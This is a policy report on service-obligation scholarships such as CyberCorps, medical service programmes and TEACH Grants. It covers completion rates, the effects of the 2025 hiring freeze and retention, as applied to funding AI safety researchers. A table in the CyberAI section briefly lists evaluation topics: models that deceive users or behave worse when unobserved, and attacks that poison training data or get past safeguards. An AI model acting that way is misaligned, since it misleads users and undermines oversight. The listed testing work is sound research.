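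Universities have a strong reason to choose students who are likely to take government jobs. A typical institution graduates four or five scholars a year, or 20 to 25 over a grant, and NSF looks at how many found government jobs when it decides whether to renew. One or two scholars who abandon their obligation can put the next grant at risk. Selectors will therefore prefer a student who has always wanted to work at the National Security Agency to a more gifted one who is undecided. That improves the placement figures but reduces the years of government service that the scholarship adds, since the first student might have gone there without it. One professor told Crawford that some universities do not bother to apply because their graduates would probably get such jobs "anyways".

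Some programmes prefer graduate students because a master's degree usually qualifies someone for more federal posts and a higher starting grade, and because graduate students have shown commitment to the field and may better understand what they are signing. Others prefer undergraduates because their university has no suitable master's programme, because selectors have known the students for years, or because there are more US citizens to choose from. Overall, 53% of scholars were taking master's degrees, 39% bachelor's degrees and 4% doctorates.

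Good candidates still get better offers. Some professors had heard of companies offering to repay a student's award so that the student could skip government service cheaply. Those offers are most tempting while a graduate waits months for a security clearance.

### Signing before you know

A Teaching Fellow who signed at 17 was committing to a career until about the age of 26. Of the 10,708 who enrolled, about 1,650 had left without graduating by the time the Public School Forum counted. Some of them had presumably found that teaching or the course did not suit them, and owed a debt as a result of leaving.

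Research is harder to judge in advance as a career than teaching, which every student has watched. An undergraduate may have good grades and enjoy reading about alignment without having spent six months on an experiment that failed. Many people discover only during a doctorate that they dislike research. A student who signs at 20 and starts serving at 25 is also guessing what the field will need five years later and which employers will still be doing safety research.

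Some CyberCorps programmes prefer graduate students, who have a better idea of what they are agreeing to. Funders of younger students can reduce the uncertainty with a trial period. A student with a four-year Army scholarship may withdraw before the second year and owe nothing, according to UW-Stevens Point, a Wisconsin university that trains officers. CyberCorps has no equivalent. An AI safety funder could pay for a supervised research project first and offer the binding contract only to students who wanted to continue. It would lose the money it spent on those who left, but those who signed would know what they were agreeing to.

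Knowing the employer also helps. The Defense Department makes a job offer when it accepts a student into its own cyber scholarship, so recipients know where they will work and can start their security clearance while they study. However, they have little say over the placement.

### Who cannot sign

The CyberCorps rule on citizenship and residence bars most foreign students from applying, and some of the federal jobs that follow the scholarship are open only to citizens. International students earn 65.2% of master's degrees in computer science and 68.6% of doctorates, according to Stanford University figures that Crawford cites. The rule therefore excludes about two-thirds of the people with the most relevant advanced training.

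Students also have to attend a participating university, and 11 states had none in 2023. Restricting where a scholarship can be used can also deter eligible people. Until 1998, Army ROTC scholarship winners could use their awards at any university with a training unit. The Army then tied each award to one university, so some applicants had to choose between their second-choice university with funding and their first choice without it. Wardynski and colleagues argue that this made Army scholarships less attractive than those of the Navy and Air Force, though they do not count how many people refused.

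A private foundation does not have to copy the citizenship rule, but a service obligation would still be riskier for foreign students. A graduate who is unable to get a work visa cannot take a qualifying job in the United States and could have to repay the full award. The foundation could reduce that risk by accepting jobs in several countries, including at the UK's AI Security Institute, and by cancelling the debt of anyone who loses the right to work.

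## How many recipients complete their service

Published completion rates for service obligations range from under 50% to over 90%. Much of the variation is associated with the time between recipients signing and starting the job, and some comes from how funders count completion.

### Doctors in 69 state programmes

The broadest comparison of designs comes from American medicine. Many US states help to pay for doctors' training in return for a period of work in places short of doctors. Pathman and colleagues (2004), in *Outcomes of states' scholarship, loan repayment, and related programs for physicians*, studied all 69 such programmes operating in 1996 without federal funding. They collected information by telephone, mailed questionnaire and secondary sources. They also surveyed 434 generalist doctors who had served in 29 of the programmes (response rate 80.3%) and a matched group of 723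 young generalists who owed no service (72.8%).

There were five types of programme. Scholarships and service-option loans enrolled medical students. Graduates could either work off a service-option loan or repay it. The other three types enrolled people closer to starting the job. Resident-support programmes paid doctors during residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Loan repayment programmes and direct incentives gave doctors money for taking the post.

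| Programme type | When the recipient signs | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service-option loan | As a student | 44.7% |
| Scholarship | As a student | 66.5% |
| Resident support, loan repayment and direct incentives | During residency or later | 93% combined |

A student who signs in the first year of medical school will start the promised work about seven years later, since a generalist needs four years of medical school and usually three of residency. In that time the student may decide to become a surgeon, marry someone whose job is in a city, or get a better offer. A doctor who signs after residency has settled most of these questions and has probably seen the clinic.

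The delay between signing and serving could by itself explain most of the difference in completion rates between scholarships and programmes that sign people later. Suppose that 5.7% of the people still planning to serve change their minds each year. After seven years 66% would be left, close to the rate for scholarships, and after one year 94% would be left, close to the rate for the other programmes. Nobody measured such a yearly rate, so the match is only suggestive. If the same rate held for researchers, a student who signed at the start of a two-year master's degree would have an 89% chance of going on to serve, and one who signed at the start of a five-year doctorate would have a 75% chance.

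The study cannot separate the effect of the signing date from other differences between the programmes. Doctors chose which one to join, and some who signed up for loan repayment may already have accepted a rural job or been about to accept one, which would raise that programme's completion rate without adding any service. The programmes also pay at different times, so a scholarship holder has already spent the award when service begins, whereas a doctor who receives loan repayment in instalments loses the next instalment by leaving.

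The terms for leaving also affect the completion rate. A service-option loan lets borrowers choose repayment, so its 44.7% rate partly reflects how many preferred to serve. The National Health Service Corps is at the other extreme. In its early years, a scholar who did not serve owed only the award plus interest, but Congress introduced a triple penalty in 1976. A funder that makes such a change should expect fewer buyouts, but some of the people deterred from buying out may default instead.

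### Did the doctors stay?

Pathman and colleagues also measured how long doctors stayed in the same practice. Of those who had served an obligation, 71% were still there after four years, compared with 61% of doctors who had never owed service. After eight years the figures were 55% and 52%. The obligated doctors stayed longer over the whole period, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.03).

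The obligation itself may account for part of the ten-point gap at four years, because some doctors would still have been working off their debt or would only just have finished. By eight years the gap had shrunk to three points. A funder might still be content with that result, because the obligated doctors were working in needier areas. People who were uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes, made up 48.5% of their patients, compared with 28.5% of the other doctors' patients. Keeping doctors in poor areas as long as their colleagues stay elsewhere is an achievement if the programmes brought them there, but some of them may have wanted to treat poor patients all along.

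The survey covered only doctors who had served, so its retention figures, and its finding that nine in ten would enrol again, leave out those who bought out or defaulted. A funder needs to combine the retention figures with the completion rates. Of every 100 students who sign for a scholarship, 66 or 67 complete their service. If 55% of those remain after eight years, about 37 of the original 100 are still in the job. The same calculation for programmes that sign people later gives about 51. The gap may be wider, since scholarships were not among the types with the best retention.

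Those types included loan repayment, direct incentives and service-option loans, even though service-option loans had the lowest completion rate. An easy exit may explain both results. Borrowers who did not want the work could repay and go elsewhere, so those who chose to serve were the most likely to enjoy it. If so, a larger penalty for leaving would raise the completion rate but bring in people who would leave as soon as they could, like the truck drivers who quit at the end of their 12-month contracts.

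The service-option loan is more attractive to an alignment funder than its completion rate suggests, because recipients who stay in service have chosen to do so when they could have repaid the loan instead. However, the strongest researchers could easily repay it from a frontier lab's salary.

### When a missing form counts as leaving

Recipients can do the promised work and still be recorded as not having done it. The US government's TEACH Grants give students up to $4,000 a year while they train as teachers. In return, they must spend four of the eight years after they finish their course teaching a shortage subject in a school that serves low-income families. If they do not, the grant becomes a federal loan, with interest charged from the date of each payment.

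For the first decade or so, recipients also had to certify every year that they were teaching in a qualifying post or still intended to. Missing the yearly deadline could turn the grant into a loan, even if the teacher was teaching the right subject in the right school. The Department of Education later let teachers who had met the service terms apply to get their grants back. Since July 2021, it has no longer converted a grant to a loan merely because the yearly form was late.

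The share of grants that became loans under the old rules is therefore a poor measure of how many recipients left teaching. It combines recipients who never taught, those whose subject or school did not qualify, and those who taught throughout but missed a deadline. Only the first two groups failed to do the qualifying teaching the government had paid for, and many in the second group were still teaching.

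Wrongly converting a teacher's grant to a loan, as if the teacher had left, can also cause the teacher to leave. A teacher who already owes the money has less reason to stay in a difficult school and may take a job in a richer district to pay the debt.

The same could happen to a researcher who moves between two approved AI safety organisations and forgets to tell the funder. A private foundation can avoid most of this problem by contacting people who miss a deadline and accepting late proof that they did the work.

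### What became of CyberCorps scholars

NSF reports to Congress on CyberCorps every two years, including the number of scholars by status. The table compares the totals in the *2021 Biennial Report* (2022) and the *2025 Biennial Report* (2026).

| Status of scholars since 2001 | October 2021 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in an approved job | 3,430 | 4,724 |
| Graduated, now repaying | 78 | 170 |
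| Left without graduating, now repaying | 101 | 123 |
| Released, with or without a degree | 80 | 97 |
| Graduated, not yet placed | 237 | 411 |
| Still studying | 781 | 621 |
| Total awards | 4,707 | 6,146 |

Of the scholars who had taken a job, entered repayment or obtained release by October 2025, 92.4% had been placed in jobs, 5.7% were repaying and 1.9% had been released. Four years earlier, the shares were 93.0%, 4.9% and 2.2%. Over those four years, placements grew by 38%, while the number of graduates in repayment more than doubled. The number of people repaying rose by 114, or about 28 a year, compared with the increase of about 18 a year that NSF assumed for its 2023 rule.

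NSF's headline placement rate is higher than any of these, at 95.3%, or 4,724 placed scholars out of 4,959 graduates. This excludes 410 graduates who were still looking for a job within the 18 months allowed, and 156 people who left without a degree and were repaying or had been released. Excluding the job seekers is reasonable, since most of them may still find a post, but excluding the people who dropped out is harder to defend, because they signed the same contract and the programme paid for their studies.

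NSF has also changed how it defines the rate. Its 2021 report gave a rate of 96%, but counted graduates who were still looking for work as successes. Under the newer definition, the 2021 rate would have been 94.1%. Placement has therefore improved by about a point on a consistent measure, although the headline rate fell slightly. The report in between, NSF's *2023 Biennial Report* (2024), gave a rate of 94%.

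The placement figures in the 2025 report's table are also inconsistent. The figures for each enrolment year add up to 4,056, but the table gives a total of 4,724. The total matches a separate list of placements by employer, so the yearly figures are probably wrong. Some look out of date. The table lists 320 of the 391 scholars who enrolled in 2022 as still studying in October 2025, although the scholarship lasts at most three years. The 2021 table does add up, so it is a better guide to what happens to a whole intake.

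By October 2021, almost everyone who enrolled in CyberCorps between 2001 and 2015 had had time to graduate and find work. Of these 2,587 scholars, 2,364 (91.4%) had taken an approved job, 140 (5.4%) were repaying their scholarships, 71 (2.7%) had been released and 12 had not been placed. About 3.6% had left without a degree. North Carolina's Teaching Fellows, who usually signed at the end of high school, lost about 15% before graduation. CyberCorps students are older and closer to finishing their studies when they sign. The difference fits the pattern among the doctors, but the two programmes also chose different kinds of people.

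The completion rate for these scholars can be no higher than 91.4%, because some scholars who were placed left before finishing their service. In the 2021 report, 254 scholars from the 2014 intake had been placed and 8 graduates were repaying. In the 2025 report, 252 had been placed and 12 were repaying, so at least two people had gone from an approved job into repayment.

### Releases

The three biennial reports give the following counts of releases. Their periods overlap, so the counts cannot be added together.

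| Report | Period | Released | Requests pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2012–2021 | 10 | 6 |
| 2023 | 2014–2023 | 12 | 4 |
| 2025 | 2018–2025 | 21, or 18 by its own breakdown | 3 |

The last row probably includes the three pending requests as releases. NSF lists three full releases during study, and four full and eleven partial releases during service, for a total of 18.

Earlier reports listed fewer partial releases, with three in the 2021 report and one in the 2023 report. Scholars with a partial release have done some of their required service but not all of it. Counting them as completers would overstate the completion rate, while counting them as failures would ignore the months or years they served.

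Most releases were among graduates who enrolled in the programme's early years. Of the 357 graduates who enrolled between 2001 and 2003, 38 had been released by October 2021, or more than one in ten. Of the more than 2,100 who enrolled from 2004 to 2015, 13 had been released. An average over all years hides this change, which is one reason to publish results separately for each intake.

### What the programme office checked

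The law requires scholars to give OPM and their university proof of employment every year, along with current contact details. GAO found in its 2022 audit that OPM was not collecting this annual proof. Scholars filled in an online form when they started work and sent a verification form when their service ended, but OPM did not check on them in between. Their universities could look up their profiles in OPM's system but did not monitor them directly during service.

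Under these arrangements, if a scholar who owed two years left after fourteen months, the programme office might not have found out until the final form was due ten months later. If nobody then followed up on the missing form, the scholar would still have been recorded as "placed". GAO concluded that the agencies could not verify whether scholars were meeting their obligations. It did not estimate how many had left early, and there may have been very few.

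In the 2021 report, published eight months before the audit, NSF listed yearly employment checks among OPM's regular tasks, and the 2025 report uses almost the same wording. By then the requirement was stronger, because the rule that NSF proposed in 2022 required scholars to send proof of employment within 30 days of starting work and again after each year of service. But GAO noted that neither agency had set a date for having a process to collect that proof. The description was wrong in 2022, so repeating it in 2025 is weak evidence that the checks now take place.

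Requiring proof every year also risks treating people who forgot to send a form as if they had left, as happened to the TEACH teachers. OPM needs a way to tell the two groups apart.

GAO also questioned which jobs count. By October 2021, 810 of the 3,426 placed scholars (24%) had gone to national laboratories or federally funded research centres, such as those run by the non-profit MITRE Corporation. These centres do research for the government, but their staff are not civil servants. NSF's call for proposals allowed up to 20% of scholars to take such jobs, but GAO was still examining whether the law allowed this at all. If those jobs did not qualify, the share of settled scholars in a qualifying job in 2021 would fall from 93% to 71%.

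An AI safety funder would face the same difficulty with non-profits that test models under contract to a government or a lab. It would have to decide before the first award whether that work counts, because changing the list of qualifying jobs later would alter its completion rate and could leave researchers in debt for jobs they took in good faith.

Collecting better information has been slow. In the 2021 report, NSF said it had no complete data on how long scholars stayed in their first post. Two years later it was seeking approval to add a question about this to OPM's online system, and it expected to start asking it in the 2024 financial year. The White House budget office must clear federal agencies' requests for information from the public, and that process was not finished until May 2025, too late for the 2025 report. OPM could also have looked up former scholars in the government's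 own hiring records, but officials told GAO they had not done so because the data had limitations.

For now NSF relies on surveys. In the latest one, 184 scholars who had recently completed their service said how long they had spent in their first post, and for 19 it was less than a year. Many of those 19 must have moved to another approved job to finish their obligation, so a funder that recorded only the first employer would have wrongly counted some of them as having left their service early.

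### What a funder must record

A funder can calculate its completion rate only if it tracks each recipient from signing to the end of the obligation. The rate for one intake is the number of people who finished all the service they owed, divided by the number who signed and whose deadline has passed. The funder should count people who dropped out of their studies in the denominator, but leave out those who still have time to serve and report them separately.

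For each recipient, the funder needs to know:

- the date of signing, the amount paid and the length of service owed;
- whether the recipient finished the training, and when;
- the start and end date of every qualifying job, confirmed by the employer;
- any extension, with the reason and the new deadline;
- the final outcome, whether full service, buyout, default, or a full or partial release, and its date.

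Employers are a better source than recipients for job dates, and asking them once a year would catch most early departures within twelve months. For research jobs, the funder should also ask what the person is working on. Someone hired by a frontier lab to study alignment may move to a product team without changing employer, and the job dates would not show the move.

Early exits all lower the completion rate, but they call for different responses from the funder depending on the reason. If a recipient repays the scholarship to join a product team, the funder may have chosen the wrong person or set the penalty too low. If a recipient loses a job because a non-profit closes, nobody is at fault. If a recipient fails to return a form, the fault is in the funder's administration.

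A young scheme's completion rate will tend to overstate how many recipients finish their service. If the scheme has grown quickly, many of its recipients will have started their jobs recently, and a rate that includes them will fall as some of them leave. The funder can avoid this by publishing an intake's rate only after its service deadline has passed. In an intake of ten researchers, one buyout changes the rate by ten percentage points, so the funder should also publish the number of people each percentage is based on.

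## When the promised jobs are missing or the terms change

Recipients can work off a service obligation only if an approved employer offers them a job. They sign years before they look for that job, and CyberCorps does not guarantee one. A graduate who searches for 18 months and finds nothing faces the same debt as one who took a private-sector job without applying for any government jobs.

The buyout formula leaves out the risk of finding no qualifying job. For a scholar with the $126,000 award from the earlier example, a 3% chance of finding none means an expected loss of $3,780. At a 25% chance the expected loss is $31,500, and anyone who is unlucky still owes the whole sum. A funder with hundreds of recipients can absorb a few such losses more easily than one graduate can. CyberCorps has a further reason to shift the risk to the funder, because the federal government is also the main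 employer and the creditor, so people end up owing it money when it stops hiring.

### Where the jobs had been

For two decades the risk looked small. NSF's 2025 biennial report covers 2,979 scholars who started their first job between 2015 and October 2025. About 82% had started within six months of graduating, and only 3% took longer than the 18 months allowed. These figures exclude anyone who never found a job.

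However, the jobs were concentrated in federal executive agencies, which employed 64% of the 3,426 scholars whom GAO counted in jobs by October 2021. Another 24% worked at national laboratories and research centres. The executive agencies' share was below the 70% the law requires, even though hiring was good at the time. The law also limits to 20% the share of jobs that are neither in those agencies nor in teaching, according to NSF's 2023 rule in the Federal Register.

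The pattern had barely changed by October 2025. In NSF's list of employers, about 63% of the 4,724 scholars who had taken jobs went to executive agencies, about 25% to laboratories and research centres, and 8% to state, local and tribal governments. The research-centre share includes 167 people at the MITRE Corporation whom NSF counts in its totals but omits from the detailed list. The National Security Agency had hired 846. A federal hiring freeze therefore threatened nearly two-thirds of the usual jobs.

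### The 2025 hiring freeze

The programme's annual job fair in January 2025 showed early signs of trouble. Student attendance rose 13% from the year before, but agencies sent 21% fewer representatives. The Trump administration took office that month and began to shrink the federal workforce.

From February, scholars received emails cancelling job offers at NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Defense Contract Management Agency. Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* drew on nearly a dozen of these emails. Some managers who had planned to hire scholars had also left or lost their jobs.

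In July, OPM emailed scholars advising them to "get creative" and look for state and local posts, and reminded them that work for a government contractor does not count. In August, the professors who run the programme on campus learned that there would be no job fair in January 2026. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reports that scholars who attended a virtual fair in September found that some agencies had no vacancies and that most of the jobs on offer would not have qualified. A fair planned for October never took place.

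By then the deadlines were close. Someone who graduated in May 2024 had until November 2025 to start a qualifying job. One master's student told Defense One that the scholarship would add $150,000 of debt to the more than $100,000 they owed from an earlier degree. Scholars told each other about vacancies and then competed for them.

An organiser told CyberScoop that more than 200 scholars had formed a group to seek relief, and Defense One reported about 250. In October 2025 the programme had 411 graduates without a job and 621 students, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of those still waiting for a placement had joined. These estimates come from the group's own organisers, and the scholars whom reporters interviewed were probably among the unhappiest, but the cancelled offers and fairs are well documented.

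NSF's headline placement rate did not reflect any of this because it leaves out graduates who are still within their 18 months. A collapse in hiring affects the rate only when deadlines pass, so it may take years to show if the agencies extend those deadlines.

NSF paused new enrolments in autumn 2025 and lifted the pause in January 2026, so only 64 scholars joined in 2025, compared with 477 in 2024. For students who could not find the required summer internship, 27 universities offered paid research projects on campus, and 76 scholars took part. These projects took the place of the internship but did not provide jobs after graduation.

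### What relief scholars received

By late 2026, the relief on public record was mostly a promise of more time. In early November 2025, during a government shutdown, OPM said it would work with NSF on a "mass deferment" of job deadlines once the shutdown ended, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. An OPM spokesperson also said the programme had sent no scholars to repayment. One scholar called the plan "performative" until it was in writing, and an organiser said extra time would do little while agencies were not hiring.

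Accounts conflict on what happened next. In December, MeriTalk described the deferment as having already given graduates more time, but that same month, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025), reporters were still asking OPM about its status. NSF's biennial report, published in January, says the agency considers deferral requests case by case. In April 2026, CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* still described the deferment as a plan. OPM and NSF do not appear to have published how long it would last or who would get it. Individual scholars may well have received extensions, but a general extension remains unconfirmed.

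A deferment would also have to extend the five-year limit for completing service, not just the time allowed for finding a job. Suppose a graduate who owes three years of service gets 12 extra months to search and starts work after 30 months. That person would finish 66 months after the scholarship ended, six months past the limit, so the deferment would only have postponed the debt.

In December 2025 CISA announced about 100 internships for scholars, but its job notice was for a "resume repository", a store of CVs from which it could recruit interns to start in May. At a virtual fair in February, CISA warned applicants that it could not hire anyone until its parent department had funding, which Congress had let lapse. It cancelled all the internships in April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026). One official apologised for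 "the run-around" that scholars had been through two years in a row. CISA said it was still hiring some graduates for critical posts.

Also in April, OPM told CyberScoop that it was confident of placing nearly all eligible scholars "within the next couple months". On 2 June, OPM director Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies that 549 people were available in the CyberCorps pool and urged them to hire from it without a new recruitment round. The pool probably included people who graduated that spring, so this figure cannot be compared directly with the 411 job seekers of the previous October, but OPM clearly still had many people to place.

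Hiring seems to have picked up later in the year. OPM added a cybersecurity job to Tech Force, its program for hiring technologists on fixed terms, and said it was recruiting CyberCorps participants among others. In September CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*), but it is unknown how many of them were scholars. People who graduated in May 2025, during the freeze, reached their original deadline in November 2026, so whether they are in debt now depends on the terms of any deferment.

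There is no sign of a general waiver. By October 2025, several scholars had written to NSF asking for a reprieve, but NSF listed only three requests for release as pending at that time. Some of the letters may not have counted as formal requests.

The freeze may deter applicants even after it ends. Several participants told CyberScoop that they would not have signed if they had known what would happen. A former White House official told Defense One that professors might stop recommending good students for a programme that could leave them in debt. No figures yet support either claim, and enrolment numbers cannot test them because of the 2025 pause.

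### The extension to AI

The government was extending the same contract to AI while scholars were looking for work. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress had asked for a study of a separate AI scholarship. NSF delivered it in August 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Scholarship for Service Initiative*. The study estimated that at least 10,000 federal staff worked with AI or had AI skills. It then forecast how many people agencies would need to hire in 2028:

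| Growth of the federal AI workforce over five years | New AI workers needed in 2028 | Of whom recent graduates in civilian posts |
|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | 730 to 1,100 | 400 to 600 |
| 100% | 2,300 to 3,400 | 1,200 to 1,900 |

The study listed experts in "AI oversight and safety" among the people the government was likely to need. But both scenarios assume growth, and within a year the administration was cutting staff. A forecast that agencies will need people does little to protect a student who relies on it when signing, since agencies needed cybersecurity staff in 2025 too.

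The proposed AI scholarship would have accepted work in the "AI mission" of a government organisation. That wording would have covered most evaluation research and probably some alignment research. The scholarship would also have involved the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing centre. NSF suggested starting where AI and cybersecurity overlap and widening the scheme later.

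So far, the government has taken only the first step. NSF's February 2026 call for proposals extended CyberCorps only to "CyberAI", which covers using AI in cybersecurity and making AI systems secure and resilient. According to NSF, the projects that won the first awards in July will teach students to use AI to detect threats, respond to incidents and examine digital evidence, and to build AI systems that withstand attack.

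Whether a safety researcher's job qualifies depends on both the topic and the employer. The programme office approves each job separately, so the table is an unofficial interpretation of the definition.

| Work | Does the topic fit "CyberAI"? |
|---|---|
| Testing whether a model can break into a computer network unaided | Very likely |
| Testing whether attackers can steal a model, poison its training data or get past its safeguards | Yes |
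| Testing whether a model deceives its users or behaves worse when unobserved | Unclear, though an agency could describe it as testing resilience |
| Designing training methods that make a model pursue its developers' intentions | Probably not, unless the job is mainly about security |

Students on the programme can at least study alignment. NSF has paid Georgia Tech, the University of Washington and the University of California, Santa Barbara to develop six courses, including "AI Alignment for Safe Downstream Applications". But the employer rule excludes METR and the frontier labs, even for a scholar who wants to continue that work after graduating.

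A student who began a two-year master's degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2028 and have until late 2029 to start a qualifying job. Nobody knows how many AI security posts the government will have by then, or whether the agencies will have widened the definition of a qualifying job.

### When a funder changes which employers count

A job can also stop qualifying after someone has taken it. Public Service Loan Forgiveness requires borrowers to work for qualifying employers for at least ten years. In October 2025 the Education Department published a rule that would have let the education secretary exclude employers with a "substantial illegal purpose". The department's examples included helping people to break immigration law. Borrowers at an excluded organisation would have had to change jobs or stop earning credit towards forgiveness.

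Two federal judges ruled in June 2026 that the changes were unlawful, shortly before the rule was due to take effect. The government dropped its appeals on 21 October, according to *The legal fight over the public service student loan forgiveness overhaul* (Newhouse, 2026). The broader list of employers therefore stands, but for almost a year borrowers had to choose jobs without knowing which ones would count.

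The borrowers were better off than a CyberCorps scholar in one respect, because a borrower whose employer stops qualifying keeps an existing debt, whereas a scholar in the same position takes on a new one. The borrowers could also rely on a statute. Someone with a foundation scholarship would have only the contract, which would offer very little protection if it let the funder revise its list of qualifying employers at any time. Even in CyberCorps, OPM warned scholars in its 2020 guidance that the guidance was subject to change.

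A scholar's work can change even when the employer remains approved. One CyberCorps scholar wrote to CyberScoop that several others had been made to switch to immigration work during their internships. Something similar could happen to an AI safety researcher if an approved institute dropped its evaluation team and offered the staff product work. The new job would still count as service if the contract listed only approved employers, but if it listed only approved topics, the researcher would go into debt because of the employer's decision.

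A foundation can prevent the first problem by setting each recipient's list of employers on the day they sign. It could add employers to that list later but not remove any. If it had a good reason to remove one, such as fraud, it could give recipients working there a year to move and count the time they had already served.

### Guaranteed posts

CyberCorps scholars proposed several remedies to CyberScoop, including a rule that the government may offer a scholarship only if a job exists for the recipient. One scholar thought the government should close the programme if it could not meet its obligations.

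The Defense Department already links scholarships to jobs through its SMART scholarship, which pays full tuition and provides summer internships and a civilian job with the department on graduation. *7 UCF Engineering Students Awarded SMART Scholarships* (Miller, 2026) describes seven new recipients at the University of Central Florida. A CyberCorps scholar at the same university had lost a placement at the Department of Homeland Security in February 2025. The Defense Department's separate cyber scholarship hosted 24 scholars in summer 2026 to look for weaknesses in AI and satellite systems, according to the department's technology office (DoW CIO, 2026).

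A guaranteed post means the graduate doesn't have to search for a job, but the funder can take on only as many students as it will have jobs for. The guarantee also depends on the employer's budget. In 2025, agencies withdrew job offers they had made to many CyberCorps scholars. A guarantee therefore needs a clause that cancels the debt if the employer does not honour it.

Small AI safety organisations would struggle to promise a job three years ahead because many do not know their funding that far out. A foundation could instead promise to pay a year's salary at any approved organisation willing to host the recipient. If ten of every 100 scholars needed this at $90,000 each, it would add $900,000, or about 7%, to the $12.6 million cost of 100 awards at $126,000 each. The foundation would get ten person-years of work, but hosts that did not have to pay might be less careful about whom they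 accepted.

### Waivers when no job exists

CyberCorps law already allows release where service is impossible or would cause extreme hardship. According to NSF's 2024 study, hardship could include a "financial or economic burden", at least in the proposed AI scheme. But NSF decides whether to grant release, and scholars cannot predict its decision when they sign or when they turn down other work.

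An automatic waiver would remove that uncertainty, but it would also tempt people who never meant to serve. OPM lets scholars take non-qualifying work while they search, so a graduate could join a frontier lab, send a few half-hearted applications to government agencies, and wait 18 months for the debt to disappear. Requiring proof of applications would catch only those who didn't bother to apply.

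Under a better rule, the recipient would owe nothing until the funder or an approved employer had made a reasonable offer of qualifying work and the recipient had turned it down. The funder would then have to find the job, which it is better placed to do than a new graduate with no contacts. To avoid disputes, it would need to define "reasonable" in advance, including the minimum salary, location and type of research.

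Waivers cost less than they seem to. A foundation that released ten scholars with debts of $126,000 each would give up $1.26 million on paper. If it could have collected only about 30%, as the trucking company did, its real loss would be about $378,000. That is less than half the cost of paying ten salaries, though the foundation would get no work in return.

OPM chose deferment, the cheapest remedy for the funder because it costs almost nothing unless the recipient later obtains release. Deferment suits a short interruption such as a shutdown. In a long hiring freeze, the graduate still owes the debt while their skills go stale and later graduates join the queue.

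### A wider list of employers

Expanding the list of eligible employers would have helped some scholars in 2025. A contractor who defends a federal network may do the same work as a civil servant, but only the civil servant's job counts towards the service obligation. A quarter of the programme's placements were already at laboratories and research centres whose staff are not civil servants, so excluding contractors was hard to justify on principle.

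Adding eligible employers helps only if they can still hire when the others cannot. OPM pointed scholars towards state and local governments, but scholars told CyberScoop that jobs there were just as scarce. An AI safety foundation could make the same mistake with a list of thirty organisations if most of them depended on the same few donors. It would be worse if the foundation were one of those donors, because a fall in its income would reduce both the scholars' job prospects and its ability to help them.

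Safety teams at frontier labs have a different source of money, so in a funding crisis they would be the most useful addition to the list of qualifying employers. But many recipients would have chosen to work there without a scholarship. A funder could count these jobs only for recipients who have searched elsewhere for a year without a reasonable offer. It could also require the job to be on a named safety team and check each year that the recipient is still on it. Some recipients would wait out the year on purpose, so the exception should apply only if the funder has also failed to find them a post.

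## Who stays after the obligation ends

Once recipients have finished their service, they can take any job without owing money. The funder gets six times as much work from a researcher who serves for two years and stays for another ten as from one who leaves when the obligation ends. But "retention" can mean several things, and the same scheme can look good on one measure and poor on another.

### The job, the kind of employer and the field

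A recipient can stay in the same job, move to a similar employer, or leave that kind of employer but remain in the field. Suppose 100 researchers finish a two-year obligation at government testing institutes and non-profits. Three years later they are doing the following:

| Work three years after the obligation | People | Same job | Same kind of employer | Same field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models where they served | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
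| Safety research at another institute or non-profit | 22 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safety research at a frontier lab | 23 | No | No | Yes |
| Building AI products | 17 | No | No | No |
| Working outside AI | 8 | No | No | No |

After the obligation ends, 30% of recipients stay in the same job, 52% stay with the same kind of employer and 75% stay in the field. At these rates, a government that funded 100 people to staff one institute would lose 70 of them, while a foundation that funded 100 people to increase safety research would lose 25.

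Real programmes face the same choice of how to measure retention. ASPE's *Indian Health Service*, a study for the US health department's planning office, examines whether clinicians stay at sites that serve Native Americans. A clinician who moves to another short-staffed area is a loss to the Indian Health Service but perhaps not to the country.

The University of Washington's *National Health Service Corps Scholarship Recipient Retention Study* used American Medical Association records of where doctors practise to follow the 6,300 Corps scholars who graduated from medical school between 1975 and 1983. It measured whether each doctor was still in the original ZIP code, county and state, and still in the same type of area, rural or urban. It also compared the scholars' locations with those of other graduates. A doctor who moved to a neighbouring rural county in the same state would count as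 having left by ZIP code and county, but as having stayed by state and rural status.

Few doctors leave medicine, so these studies mostly show where doctors practise. The closest medical parallel to a safety researcher who joins a product team is a doctor who moves from a poor area to a rich one.

### Ten years after the National Health Service Corps

The largest recent analysis is *National Health Service Corps* (Negrusa, Hogan and colleagues, 2016), from the Lewin Group, a consultancy working for the US health department. The team started with records of all 28,388 clinicians who entered the Corps between 2000 and 2015. Those records stop when a clinician leaves, so the team used bills sent to Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to find where 12,093 of them worked from 2005 to 2014. Dentists are almost entirely missing from the Medicare data because they rarely bill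 Medicare. A commercial database located 24,173 of the clinicians in January 2015 and gave nearly identical retention rates.

The analysis measures staying by shortage area, a place or facility that the government has designated as short of clinicians. "Same area" means the shortage area and county where the clinician served, so it includes people who moved to another clinic nearby and overstates how many kept the same job. The table gives the rates for primary care clinicians and separately shows those who finished their service in a federally qualified health centre, a type of clinic that serves poorer patients.

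| Years since service ended | Same area, all | Same area, health centres | Any shortage area, all | Any shortage area, health centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 49.1% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 32.8% | 41.9% | 73.2% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 29.8% | 39.5% | 70.4% | 70.9% |
| 5 | 27.1% | 35.4% | 69.6% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 19.0% | 30.7% | 67.5% | 72.3% |

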